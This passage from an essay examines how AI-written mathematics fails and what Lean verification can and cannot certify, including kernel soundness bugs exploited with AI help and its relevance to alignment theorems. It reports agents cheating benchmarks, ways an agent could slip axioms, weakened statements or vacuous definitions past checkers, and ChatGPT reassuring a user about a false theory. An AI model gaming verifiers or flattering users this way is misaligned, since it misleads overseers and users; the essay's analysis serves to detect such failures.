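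Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error remaining in any principal result. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they organised the project, wrote some of the material they were assessing, and don't claim to have reconstructed all ten proofs. The assessments also vary a lot in depth. One reviewer asked for major revision of the result on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which puts an upper limit on the volume of certain convex shapes. The reviewer had no counterexample but found several analytic steps too compressed to check. Until someone writes those steps out, it is hard to say whether any of the five failures applies.

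Another of the ten results has better evidence, which is independent of its proof. OpenAI's model had shown that it is hard to approximate the nearest grid point to a given point in $n$ dimensions, even to within a factor of $n^{1/400}$ of the smallest distance. A later paper by Song raised the factor to nearly $n^{1/8}$. In 100 million dimensions, the first factor is about 1.05 and the second about 10. If getting within a factor of 10 is hard, getting within 1.05 must be hard too. So if Song's theorem is correct and uses the same definitions and assumptions, it implies OpenAI's, and an error in OpenAI's proof would matter little to whether the result is true.

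### Collections in which someone graded the failures

A release contains only the work its author thought was successful. Collections in which reviewers graded bad attempts as well as good ones better show how AI mathematics usually fails, though the older collections cover models that are now well out of date.

In IMProofBench, a 2025 benchmark of research-level proof problems, mathematicians graded the models' full written arguments. GPT-5, the best model at the time, gave completely correct solutions to 22% of the problems. About 10% of solutions showed a basic misunderstanding of the mathematics. Such misunderstandings differ from calculation slips, and their frequency is probably the closest thing in these collections to a count of incoherence.

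In *Gödel Test* (2025), Feldman and Karbasi tested GPT-5 on five new conjectures in combinatorial optimisation. They gave it one or two background papers for each but did not tell it what results they expected. The model produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems. On one of these it derived a different bound from the one they had conjectured, and they found that its bound was valid and their conjecture was false. It failed on the fourth problem, which required combining results from two papers. On the fifth it proposed the algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind but analysed it incorrectly. The algorithm was well defined, so this error was a false argument rather than incoherent formalism.

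First Proof, in February 2026, was harder. Eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their own current research and gave everyone a week to prove them. According to Liu, OpenAI's internal model got about five right, and Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, had six accepted by a majority of assessors. OpenAI attempted all ten, and for some of the proofs in its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), people chose the best of a few attempts. One proof that OpenAI first thought likely to be correct turned out to be incorrect after outside experts criticised it.

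A second batch of ten problems has since appeared. Nie and colleagues collected 94 graded solutions to the 20 problems, of which 59 were invalid. People wrote 17 of the solutions, and the other 77 came from AI models or from groups that tested them. Between 55% and 77% of those 77 were invalid, depending on how many of the human solutions were. These solutions were less filtered, and experts had found the problems hard enough to be worth publishing. The error rate is more than a hundred times the 0.4% from October, although the two figures don't measure the same thing.

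The same team re-examined Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for competition-level problems. They judged 163 solutions invalid and 37 valid. Five of the invalid solutions are especially useful as clear examples of plausible errors, because expert annotators had originally passed them.

| What the solution did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Claimed that every interior cut of a divided rectangle runs all the way across it | False |
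| Cited a theorem that doesn't exist, which gave a probability of 1/2 where the right answer is about 1/3 | False |
| Proved an upper bound and then used it as an exact value | False |
| Showed that an event is equivalent to itself | Vacuous |
| Left out the half of the proof that establishes the upper bound | Irrelevant, as far as the missing half is concerned |

The second row is debatable. The cited theorem does not exist, so the citation is undefined, but the solution used it to make a definite claim about a probability, and that claim is false.

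The error in the first row is easy to check by hand. The problem concerns dividing a large rectangle into smaller ones so that no three share a corner. The solution relied on the false claim that every cut must then run from one side of the large rectangle to the other, leaving only parallel strips. One counterexample is a 2-by-2 square whose top half is a single rectangle, 2 wide and 1 high, and whose bottom half is two unit squares. The vertical cut between the unit squares stops at the centre of the large square, where only two corners meet because the point lies in the middle of the top rectangle's lower side. This division obeys the rule but isn't made of parallel strips. The rest of the proof counted moves along the strips, so it fails too.

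A proof can also be technically correct but answer the wrong question. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues tried Google's system on 700 Paul Erdős problems that a database listed as open. After an AI filter removed the weakest attempts, human experts graded 200 candidate solutions. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Liu credits the system with solving four open problems on its own.

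The other 50 were correct answers to some literal reading of the problem, often a trivial one. For example, if the problem is to find a set of integers that avoids some pattern, but the statement omits the intended requirement that the set be infinite, the empty set is a correct answer. Checking the steps would not reveal that such solutions are vacuous or irrelevant. They make up 27% of the 187 failures in this collection, a large share for a category that people rarely think of as error.

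### Amateurs with a breakthrough

The clearest published case of incoherence comes from outside professional mathematics. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, The New York Times, August 2025) reconstructs three weeks of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. The conversation began with a question about pi, and over about 300 hours Brooks and ChatGPT developed a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers emerge over time. ChatGPT told Brooks that the theory could break widely used encryption, and he wrote to security agencies to warn them. He repeatedly asked whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Google's Gemini, which hadn't been part of the conversation, finally rated the chance of a genuine discovery as close to zero.

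The mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the material for the newspaper and complained that it blurred technical terms with informal meanings of the same words. Such unstable definitions help explain why Brooks made no progress by asking for checks. If "number" has its usual meaning in one sentence and means something that changes over time in the next, an objection to one meaning doesn't address the other.

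This case shows that fluent formalism can convince a careful but untrained reader for weeks, even if the reader keeps asking the right question. But one well-reported case can't show how common such episodes are, and ChatGPT has changed several times since then.

Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that amateurs also entered First Proof. They faced much less of this danger because the organisers had fixed the statements and already knew the proofs, so someone could tell quite quickly if an entry was wrong. Brooks had no set problem to solve, and the chatbot was making up both the question and the answer.

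### How much of this is incoherence

Most of the documented errors in serious AI mathematics are ordinary. The withdrawn manuscripts had a wrong sign, and the rectangle solution had a false lemma. The mistakes in the 11 preprints also look ordinary, though Nie and colleagues don't classify them. A paper whose central term had no meaning would be hard to revise without changing its conclusion.

If the basic misunderstandings in IMProofBench are a fair proxy for incoherence, about one in ten AI solutions to exactly stated problems was incoherent in 2025. Current models probably do better on such problems. The Erdős collection suggests that vacuous and irrelevant answers are more common than incoherent ones, at least when a problem's wording leaves a loophole. Both estimates are rough, and people chose what went into each collection.

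The kind of error found depends most on the choice of problems. Famous open problems and competition problems both use terms with settled meanings, so we should expect false steps but little incoherence, however well the model invents concepts. Even so, people have disputed whether the formal version of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations matches the written one.

*Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) describes errors made while drafting a proof with AI. Its author spent about three days building the proof with GPT-5.6 Sol and another day repairing it. The AI agents proposed claims stronger than the proof needed, and the author dropped some of these after counterexamples were found. The dropped claims do not appear in the final paper, so a survey of final papers would underestimate how often the model makes errors, by an unknown amount.

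A repaired proof can also contain errors that later reviews miss. Liu describes a manuscript in which GPT-6 Pro proved a conjecture about two ways of building a basis for the same space. A checker found a major error, GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three further AI reviews found no problems. The checker then found a second error that broke the repaired proof.

Lists of confirmed errors also tend to undercount incoherence, even when the reviewers are good. Sienicki and Sienicki count something as a confirmed error only if there is a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a reproducible counterexample. This rule is sensible and protects authors from vague complaints, but a sentence with an undefined term may contain none of these four things. The reviewer can then report only that the passage is unclear or that checking is incomplete, and neither counts as a confirmed error.

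Press coverage, by contrast, overrepresents failures. Newspapers report that a chatbot persuaded someone of a world-changing theory, but not that thousands of people asked about pi and got a decent answer.

Alignment theory often lacks settled terms. An agent that proposes a new definition of corrigibility and then proves a theorem about it is, in this one respect, closer to Brooks's ChatGPT than to the model OpenAI used on open problems. The October figures are almost no help in estimating how often such a definition would make sense. The March 2026 complaint from agent foundations theorists is thin evidence, but it is still some of the most direct available.

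## What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, rejects a proof that contains a sign error like the one behind OpenAI's three withdrawals. Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

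### How Lean accepts a proof

Every object in Lean has a type, which determines what one can do with it. The type of 3 is "natural number", and the type of a reward might be "function from actions to real numbers". Lean rejects a definition if its types don't fit together. If correlation takes two rewards, then $\text{corr}(R_H,\pi)$ is an error because it has a policy in place of the second reward. Lean also rejects any formula that contains an undeclared symbol.

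Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type, so Lean can check a proof by checking its type. A proof of "if $n$ is odd, then $n^2$ is odd" is a function that takes a proof that a number is odd and returns a proof that its square is odd. Given a proof that 3 is odd, it returns a proof that 9 is odd. If someone gives it a proof that 4 is even, Lean reports a type error and rejects the step.

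De Moura uses odd numbers as an example in a set of slides. A number $n$ is odd if there is some $k$ with $n=2k+1$, so a proof that 3 is odd consists of a value for $k$ and a proof that $3=2k+1$. Giving $k=2$ produces an error, because $2\cdot 2+1$ is 5. To prove that the square of an odd number is odd, we use the fact that if $n=2k+1$ then $n^2=2(2k^2+2k)+1$. The proof gives $2k^2+2k$ as the new value, and Lean checks the algebra.

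People and AI systems rarely write such proofs out in full. They use tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. A tactic may have bugs, and an AI may choose one for a mistaken reason, but the finished proof still goes to the kernel, a small program that only checks proofs. The Lean Language Reference explains that a bug in a tactic therefore doesn't threaten the soundness of the whole system.

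The kernel is only as reliable as the logic it implements, and that logic is well understood. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when ordinary set theory is still free of them after adding the assumption that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals (extremely large infinite sizes) exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove that the two systems also agree on which statements about whole numbers, and sets of whole numbers, have proofs. Bugs in the kernel are a more realistic worry than contradictions in its logic.

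### Gaps, axioms and fixed statements

Lean lets authors postpone a proof by writing `sorry` in its place and carrying on as if the statement were proved. Internally, `sorry` is an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Authors can also add their own axioms. An agent could add the axiom that every model trained in a certain way is honest and derive a safety theorem from it, and the kernel would accept every step.

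Lean's editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the ticks also appear when the theorem relies on an earlier one that contains a `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. For a complete proof, the list should contain nothing beyond three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice.

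An assumption written into the theorem's statement won't appear on this list. If the agent's theorem begins "if every model trained this way is honest", only someone who reads the statement will notice the problem.

A submitter could also swap the theorem for an easier one. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, prevents this by fixing the statement in advance. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file with the statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof, and the submitter writes a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool builds both files in a sandbox so that the submitted code can't tamper with the rest of the computer. It accepts the solution only if the two statements and every definition they use match, the proof relies on no axioms outside a permitted list, and the kernel accepts the proof.

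Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones, and recommend the tool comparator for both. De Moura's slides quote a reason from the mathematician Terence Tao, who worries about backdoors in proof assistants because reinforcement learning "is just so good at finding these". In 39 attempts, the agents that Chen and colleagues tested on alignment failures cheated to get a better benchmark score. Agents could also cheat to get a kernel to accept a proof, since acceptance is a kind of score.

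In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All seven built successfully. Listing the axioms exposed two tricks, and rerunning the kernel exposed one that had bypassed the kernel check. Three more tricks passed every kernel because they changed the statement's meaning and then gave a valid proof of the changed statement. Comparator can detect a changed definition by checking it against a trusted challenge file, but a person still has to make sure that file is correct.

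### What happens to the five failures

| Failure | What Lean rules out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | Undeclared symbols and operations on the wrong type of object | An expression with no value in ordinary mathematics, such as 0/0 |
| Unstable | One formal term with two definitions | A definition that depends on an arbitrary choice |
| False | Invalid steps, and so any proof of a false formal statement, if the kernel works and the axioms are true | A false written claim attached to a true formal one |
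| Vacuous | Nothing | Conditions that nothing can meet, or a definition that makes the theorem trivial |
| Irrelevant | Nothing | A true theorem that doesn't support the author's claim |

Lean would have rejected all five Hard2Verify solutions that expert annotators had wrongly passed, provided the theorems were stated correctly. Nobody can prove a false lemma about cuts in a rectangle, and a solution that omits half the argument has not proved the whole theorem. However, Lean would have accepted all 50 Erdős solutions that were technically correct but missed the intended question, if the formal statements had contained the same loopholes as the written ones.

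Lean can make a vacuous statement more misleading by certifying it. For example, no agent can correctly predict all its own actions and always do the opposite of what it predicts, so the statement that every such agent is harmless has a very short Lean proof, with no `sorry` and no added axioms.

Formalising a definition does at least force its author to notice some arbitrary choices. The alignment score compared the human's reward with "the reward the policy optimises", although many rewards explain the same behaviour. Lean requires a definition that returns exactly one reward. The author could use a rule, such as assigning 1 to the chosen action and 0 to the others, which gives a score of about 0.58 in the three-action example. Lean would accept a proof of that number, and readers would have to look up the definition to learn that the score depends on the rule.

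Alternatively, the author could use the axiom of choice to pick some reward that fits the behaviour, without specifying which. Nobody could then prove that the score is 1 or that it is −0.41, because both remain possible. The author could prove a bound on the score only if it held for every reward that fits. This definition is safer than the arbitrary rule, though it looks less concrete.

### How undefined quantities survive

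Functions in Lean are total, meaning they return a value for every input of the right type. Division takes two numbers, and 0 is a number, so 1/0 must have a value. Mathlib sets it to 0, which Lean users call a junk value.

Junk values make proofs shorter. The rule $(a+b)/c=a/c+b/c$ holds in Lean even when $c$ is 0, since both sides are then 0, so a proof can use it without checking that $c$ is nonzero. Lean also assigns the value 0 to the integral of a function that has no integral. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a record of conversations among Lean users, Sebastien Gouezel noted that the formula for changing variables in an integral therefore needs no check that the integral exists. Rules that fail at zero still need conditions. For example, $(a/c)\cdot c=a$ is false in Lean when $a=1$ and $c=0$, so the theorem requires $c$ to be nonzero.

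Suppose someone writes the alignment score into Lean using the correlation formula unchanged. For the constant reward (1, 1, 1), the score is 0/0, which Lean evaluates to 0 without warning.

On the usual scale, a correlation of 0 means "uncorrelated", which is a substantive finding. The reward (1, 0, 11/19) has a real score of 0 against the human's rewards of (1, 0.9, 0), because the positive and negative terms in the numerator cancel while the denominator is positive. A constant reward permits the same choice of action and also scores 0, but its 0 is only a convention. If a paper calls a policy "not anti-aligned" when its score is at least 0, a policy with a constant reward qualifies, and Lean will accept the proof.

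Integrals can cause more dangerous errors, because expected values are integrals. Suppose an AI causes 2 units of harm with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the expected harm is infinite, but Mathlib's standard integral for real-valued functions returns 0. A theorem about every system whose "expected harm is below 0.01" would then apply to this one.

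Lean's users know about this risk. In a later discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jireh Loreaux wrote of being "pretty convinced" that junk values are worth the possible misinterpretation, and that they don't lead to invalid proofs. James Hanson, in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), objected to one defense of the convention, the claim that nothing in mathematics is undefined, because mathematicians talk about undefined quantities all the time. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, argues that one alternative, adding a third truth value for undefined statements, would mean giving up classical logic.

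Loreaux is right about the proofs, but a safety assessment depends on how the results are interpreted. The usual fix is to state an explicit condition, such as "the reward is not constant" or "the expected harm exists", and a reader can look for one. Trying to prove something obvious can also reveal a missing condition. For example, an attempt to prove in Lean that every reward has a correlation of 1 with itself would fail for constant rewards, whose correlation with themselves is 0 in Lean.

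### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard addressed claims of this kind on 12 November in a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly when an AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes their wording:

1. "Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?"
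2. "does the code compile?"
3. "does the code prove the theorem as stated?"
4. "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"

Buzzard illustrates the problem of matching statements using a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\geq 3$. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. A false statement like this is fairly harmless, since nobody will be able to prove it, but a statement that is accidentally too weak is worse, because Lean will accept its proof.

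Some formal statements in OpenAI's October release are much weaker than the claims in the papers they accompany. Around 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, while Leech and colleagues' figure of 42% counts problems with a complete Lean proof. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38, or 13%, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mastodon, believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

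OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some formalisations were finished. But a reader who takes "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" would be wrong about roughly one in eight of these theorems. Even when the code includes the main theorem, the Lean proof may differ from the paper's. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's result on fluid flow.

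None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors. All three failures came from a single sign error, and because 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, the error had a better than even chance of occurring among them anyway.

Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of code from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

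Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, but a proof rules out only some mistakes. In its usual form, the theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a mistaken definition dropped a group from the list, the statement would be false and have no valid proof. But if a mistake made the list too long, the statement would still be true and might be easier to prove.

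Some proofs are now so large that it is hard to compile them, which means having Lean process all of the code. Anthropic's AI generated 13 million lines in 11 days for its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Hales. Mathlib, which people built over many years, has about 2.5 million. Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile the Fermat proof and declined to make any claim about it until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. At least one AI-era project exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the present way of checking proofs with outside kernels doesn't scale that far.

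Listing the axioms and running comparator can show whether code that compiles also proves the theorem as stated. Buzzard wrote that people hadn't yet run all the relevant tests on many of the OpenAI papers, though there was no reason to expect failures. These checks leave open the possibility of bugs in the kernel, which most users would have thought far-fetched before the summer of 2026.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

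On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it, but it was wrong. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the error to how the kernel handled certain type definitions.

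Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its members. When such a definition places the new type inside another one, as in "a tree is a node with a list of trees", the kernel generates an auxiliary type and checks that. A bug arose when the outer type (the one in the position of "list") had a parameter that none of its own fields mentioned. The parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An attacker could supply a badly typed expression, derive a contradiction, and use the contradiction to "prove" any statement.

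Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads such code did check the parameter. The exploit instead used a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. This limits the danger for people checking their own work, but not for people checking work by an AI that can write such programs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the exploit worked even through comparator.

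On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a patched version the same day. Six days earlier, another patch, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), had fixed a different soundness bug. That bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't affect comparator.

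### What independent kernels add

Independent kernels are meant to protect against a bug in any single checker. If two teams write separate checkers, a bogus proof has to exploit a bug in each to be accepted by both. *Lean4Lean* (2024) made the case for independent kernels, arguing that testing rarely finds soundness bugs because they tend to occur where the developers never thought to look.

The Collatz disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the disproof also exploited. Someone had reported that bug and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the report about the official kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report.

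In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) responded to this episode by comparing independent checking to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed.

That changed within days. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the official kernel for further mistakes, and by de Moura's account nanoda caught all those the AI found. OpenAI's models also found three more routes to a contradiction, which Lean's developers closed in September. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that nanoda caught the exploits of one route but accepted a bogus proof that used another. The third relied on a memory fault in Lean's own runtime, which nanoda doesn't use.

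A second kernel helps a lot, but two kernels don't fail independently. The checker lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its author had ported that part from the official kernel. But Lean's developers believe lean4lean didn't have the September bug that nanoda missed. Running all three would probably have stopped every September exploit.

Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and one command runs them all. One of them, con-leche, has a proof of consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking algorithm. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The official kernel checked the proof, so the argument is somewhat circular. A translation of con-leche into Rust, called con-ron, gives some protection against bugs in Lean's compiler.

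Even a perfect kernel wouldn't protect someone who relies only on what the screen shows. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical few-line proof with blue ticks beside it. The fault was in a function for slicing text, and the kernel's logic was sound. For an important AI-written proof, it is sensible to run comparator with several up-to-date kernels.

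### Definitions for alignment theory

With those precautions, a false proof of a fixed statement is now unlikely to go undetected. The harder problem in alignment theory is arriving at a fixed statement. Some of the field can start from existing definitions. The simple exact argument about two agents' latents uses random variables, functions and conditional independence, all of which Mathlib defines. Results about which rewards fit a policy's behaviour mostly need finite sets, probabilities and sums. De Moura estimates in his slides that Mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research mathematics.

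That estimate is about established mathematics, so it doesn't cover terms such as "corrigible" and "scheming", whose meaning is still in dispute. Someone has to write a definition of each term, and a successful proof is much weaker evidence that the definition is right than it was for the finite simple groups. Mathematicians already believed the classification, so they had reason to expect a proof if the definitions were right, but nobody knows in advance whether a new theorem about corrigibility should be true.

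Comparator can let the submitter supply a definition, which its documentation shows can be abused. In the documentation's example, the challenge is to give a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the expected answer is "true" or "false". A submitter can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof of equivalence immediate. According to Reservoir's page on the tool, an additional check, possibly by a human, is therefore required whenever a submitter supplies a definition. An agent asked to define corrigibility and prove that a training method produces it could define every agent as corrigible, and all five kernels would accept the proof.

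## Whether the formal statement says what the text says

The kernel and comparator establish what a piece of Lean code proves, but not whether the code is about the same thing as the paper, because the paper is in English and neither program reads it. Researchers call this agreement in meaning faithfulness, and it applies to statements and proofs separately. A formal statement is faithful if it makes the same claim as the written theorem. A formal proof is faithful if its steps follow the written argument, so that a mistake in that argument would also appear in the code.

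A Lean proof of exactly the right theorem may have nothing in common with the argument in the paper. Code can also follow the paper's argument but state a different theorem. For example, it could follow Euclid's argument that no finite list contains every prime, but state as its theorem only that some prime is larger than 100.

### A wrong proof that became a right one

Bastounis and colleagues show how easily a proof can lose its faithfulness. Their theorem is that

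$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\geq 0\quad\text{for all }x\geq -1$$

and their deliberately bad proof factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and adds that both factors are nonnegative. Both steps are wrong. At $x=0$ the polynomial is 1 but the supposed factorisation gives −1, and $x-1$ is negative for every $x$ below 1.

They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned code that Lean accepted, but the code used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, which is a square times a nonnegative factor. The theorem was true, and the formal statement matched it. But anyone who heard only that "the proof was translated and Lean accepted it" would wrongly conclude that the written proof was sound.

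This is to be expected from the usual procedure, in which a model writes code, Lean checks it, and the model revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the code with the steps of the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation can't pass, so the procedure succeeds only when the model finds a different proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to compare the new text with the original.

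### The Navier–Stokes lemma

A milder case of the same problem occurred in one of the best-known AI results of the year. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that a solution can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that most people who say "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions with no outside force, so readers need to compare even the headline with the theorem.

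Bastounis and colleagues compared the 166-page written proof with the code and found that some of the lemmas differ. One concerns an operator $N$ that differentiates a function along a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus (a square whose opposite edges are glued together). The lemma limits how large a function can become when one undoes $N$. Write $\|F\|_r$ for the largest size reached by $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$. The two versions are

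$$\text{paper: }\|N^{-1}F\|_m\leq C_m\|F\|_{m+4}\qquad\text{Lean: }\|N^{-1}F\|_m\leq K_m\|F\|_{m+5}$$

We can see where the 4 comes from by splitting $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the wave of frequency $k$ has size at most about $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Undoing $N$ can multiply this by about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by $|k|^m$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions there are roughly $r$ frequencies at distance $r$ from zero, so the total behaves like the sum of $r\cdot r^{-3}=1/r^2$, which is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent 4 where the paper has 3, so it needs one more derivative.

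So the Lean lemma is weaker than the written one, since it assumes more about $F$. By the count above, the written bound looks right as well, but Lean hasn't checked it. Another mismatch concerns the fluid's pressure. The paper bounds an integral using only the size of a velocity difference, and relies on a published theorem for one step. The Lean proof avoids that theorem, but its bound also involves the velocity's rate of change.

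Neither mismatch threatens the main result. Bastounis and colleagues grant that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the written proof still needs the same refereeing as any other. That seems right, although the Lean code is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the fluid can blow up. Someone who reuses the lemma with four derivatives in another paper would be relying on a step that no program has checked.

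People who write safety assessments are often in the second position. They usually need to know why a theorem holds and which conditions it depends on, so that they can judge whether those conditions hold for a real model. They will get this from the written argument.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim, much more generally, that faithful translation by AI is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide, for any computer program, whether it will ever stop, and no program can do this in every case.

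The argument uses an imaginary textbook with an endless list of polynomials. For a particular polynomial $p$ on the list, the textbook defines $n$ as the least natural number for which $p(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$ has no solution in natural numbers $x_1,\dots,x_k$. It then sets $r=1/(n+1)$ and states that $(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1$. The algebra is trivial, but if no such $n$ exists, then $r$ refers to nothing, and a faithful translator should decline to translate the statement. The paper proves that when $k$ is at least 9, no program can tell for every polynomial whether $n$ exists, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem. Adding layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition makes the task harder, without limit.

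The trap occurs, for example, when $p=x_1+x_2-n$. For every $n$ the equation has the solution $x_1=n$, $x_2=0$, so no $n$ qualifies. Lean's standard function for the least element of a set returns the junk value 0 when the set is empty. In a translation that uses this function, $r=1$ and the remark becomes the statement that 4 equals 4, which Lean accepts.

But the theorem covers only a translator that must, for every case in an infinite family, give either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. It doesn't cover a translator that may reply "it isn't clear that this number exists". Bastounis and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that an AI translator must admit there are cases it can't decide. A translator could also require the author to prove that $n$ exists, by writing a definition that Lean accepts only with that proof. Mathematicians already expect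 anyone who writes "the least $n$ such that" to give a reason to think there is one, and in an ordinary paper that reason is usually nearby.

Theorem proving has a similar limit. No program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, yet AI systems prove hard theorems because they only have to succeed on the statements people give them. The result about translation rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but it can't be used to estimate how often a translator will fail on real papers. That requires counting the failures.

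### What one missing word does

Before the counts, it helps to see what a failure looks like. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the extreme value theorem, which textbooks often state as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". (A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded.) They give three translations, all of which pass Lean's type check:

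| Translation | Status |
|---|---|
| If $K$ is compact and nonempty, some $x$ in $K$ has $f(y)\leq f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$. | Faithful |
| If $K$ is compact, some $x$ in $K$ has $f(y)\leq f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$. | False when $K$ is empty |
| If $K$ is compact and nonempty, then for every $y$ in $K$ some $x$ in $K$ has $f(y)\leq f(x)$. | Trivially true, since $x$ can be $y$ |

The English sentence leaves out the word "nonempty", so the most literal translation is the false one, and a faithful translator has to add the word. The *Annals* papers whose theorems were false as written had similar gaps. A faithful translation matches what the author meant, so the translator always has to guess a little at the author's intent.

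Nobody can prove the false version, but it is dangerous as an assumption. Suppose an agent proves "if the extreme value theorem holds, this training method converges", but omits "nonempty" from the formal statement of the theorem. Applying the assumption to the empty set produces a member of the empty set, which is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the method converges. Lean would accept the proof, and listing the axioms wouldn't reveal the problem.

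The trivial version replaces "some $x$ for every $y$" with "for every $y$ some $x$". The same change would be easy to miss in a safety claim. "Some monitor with at most 100 rules blocks every attack and no harmless message" would be a remarkable theorem. "For every attack, some monitor with at most 100 rules blocks it and no harmless message" is nearly worthless, because each attack can have its own monitor, with one rule that blocks that exact message.

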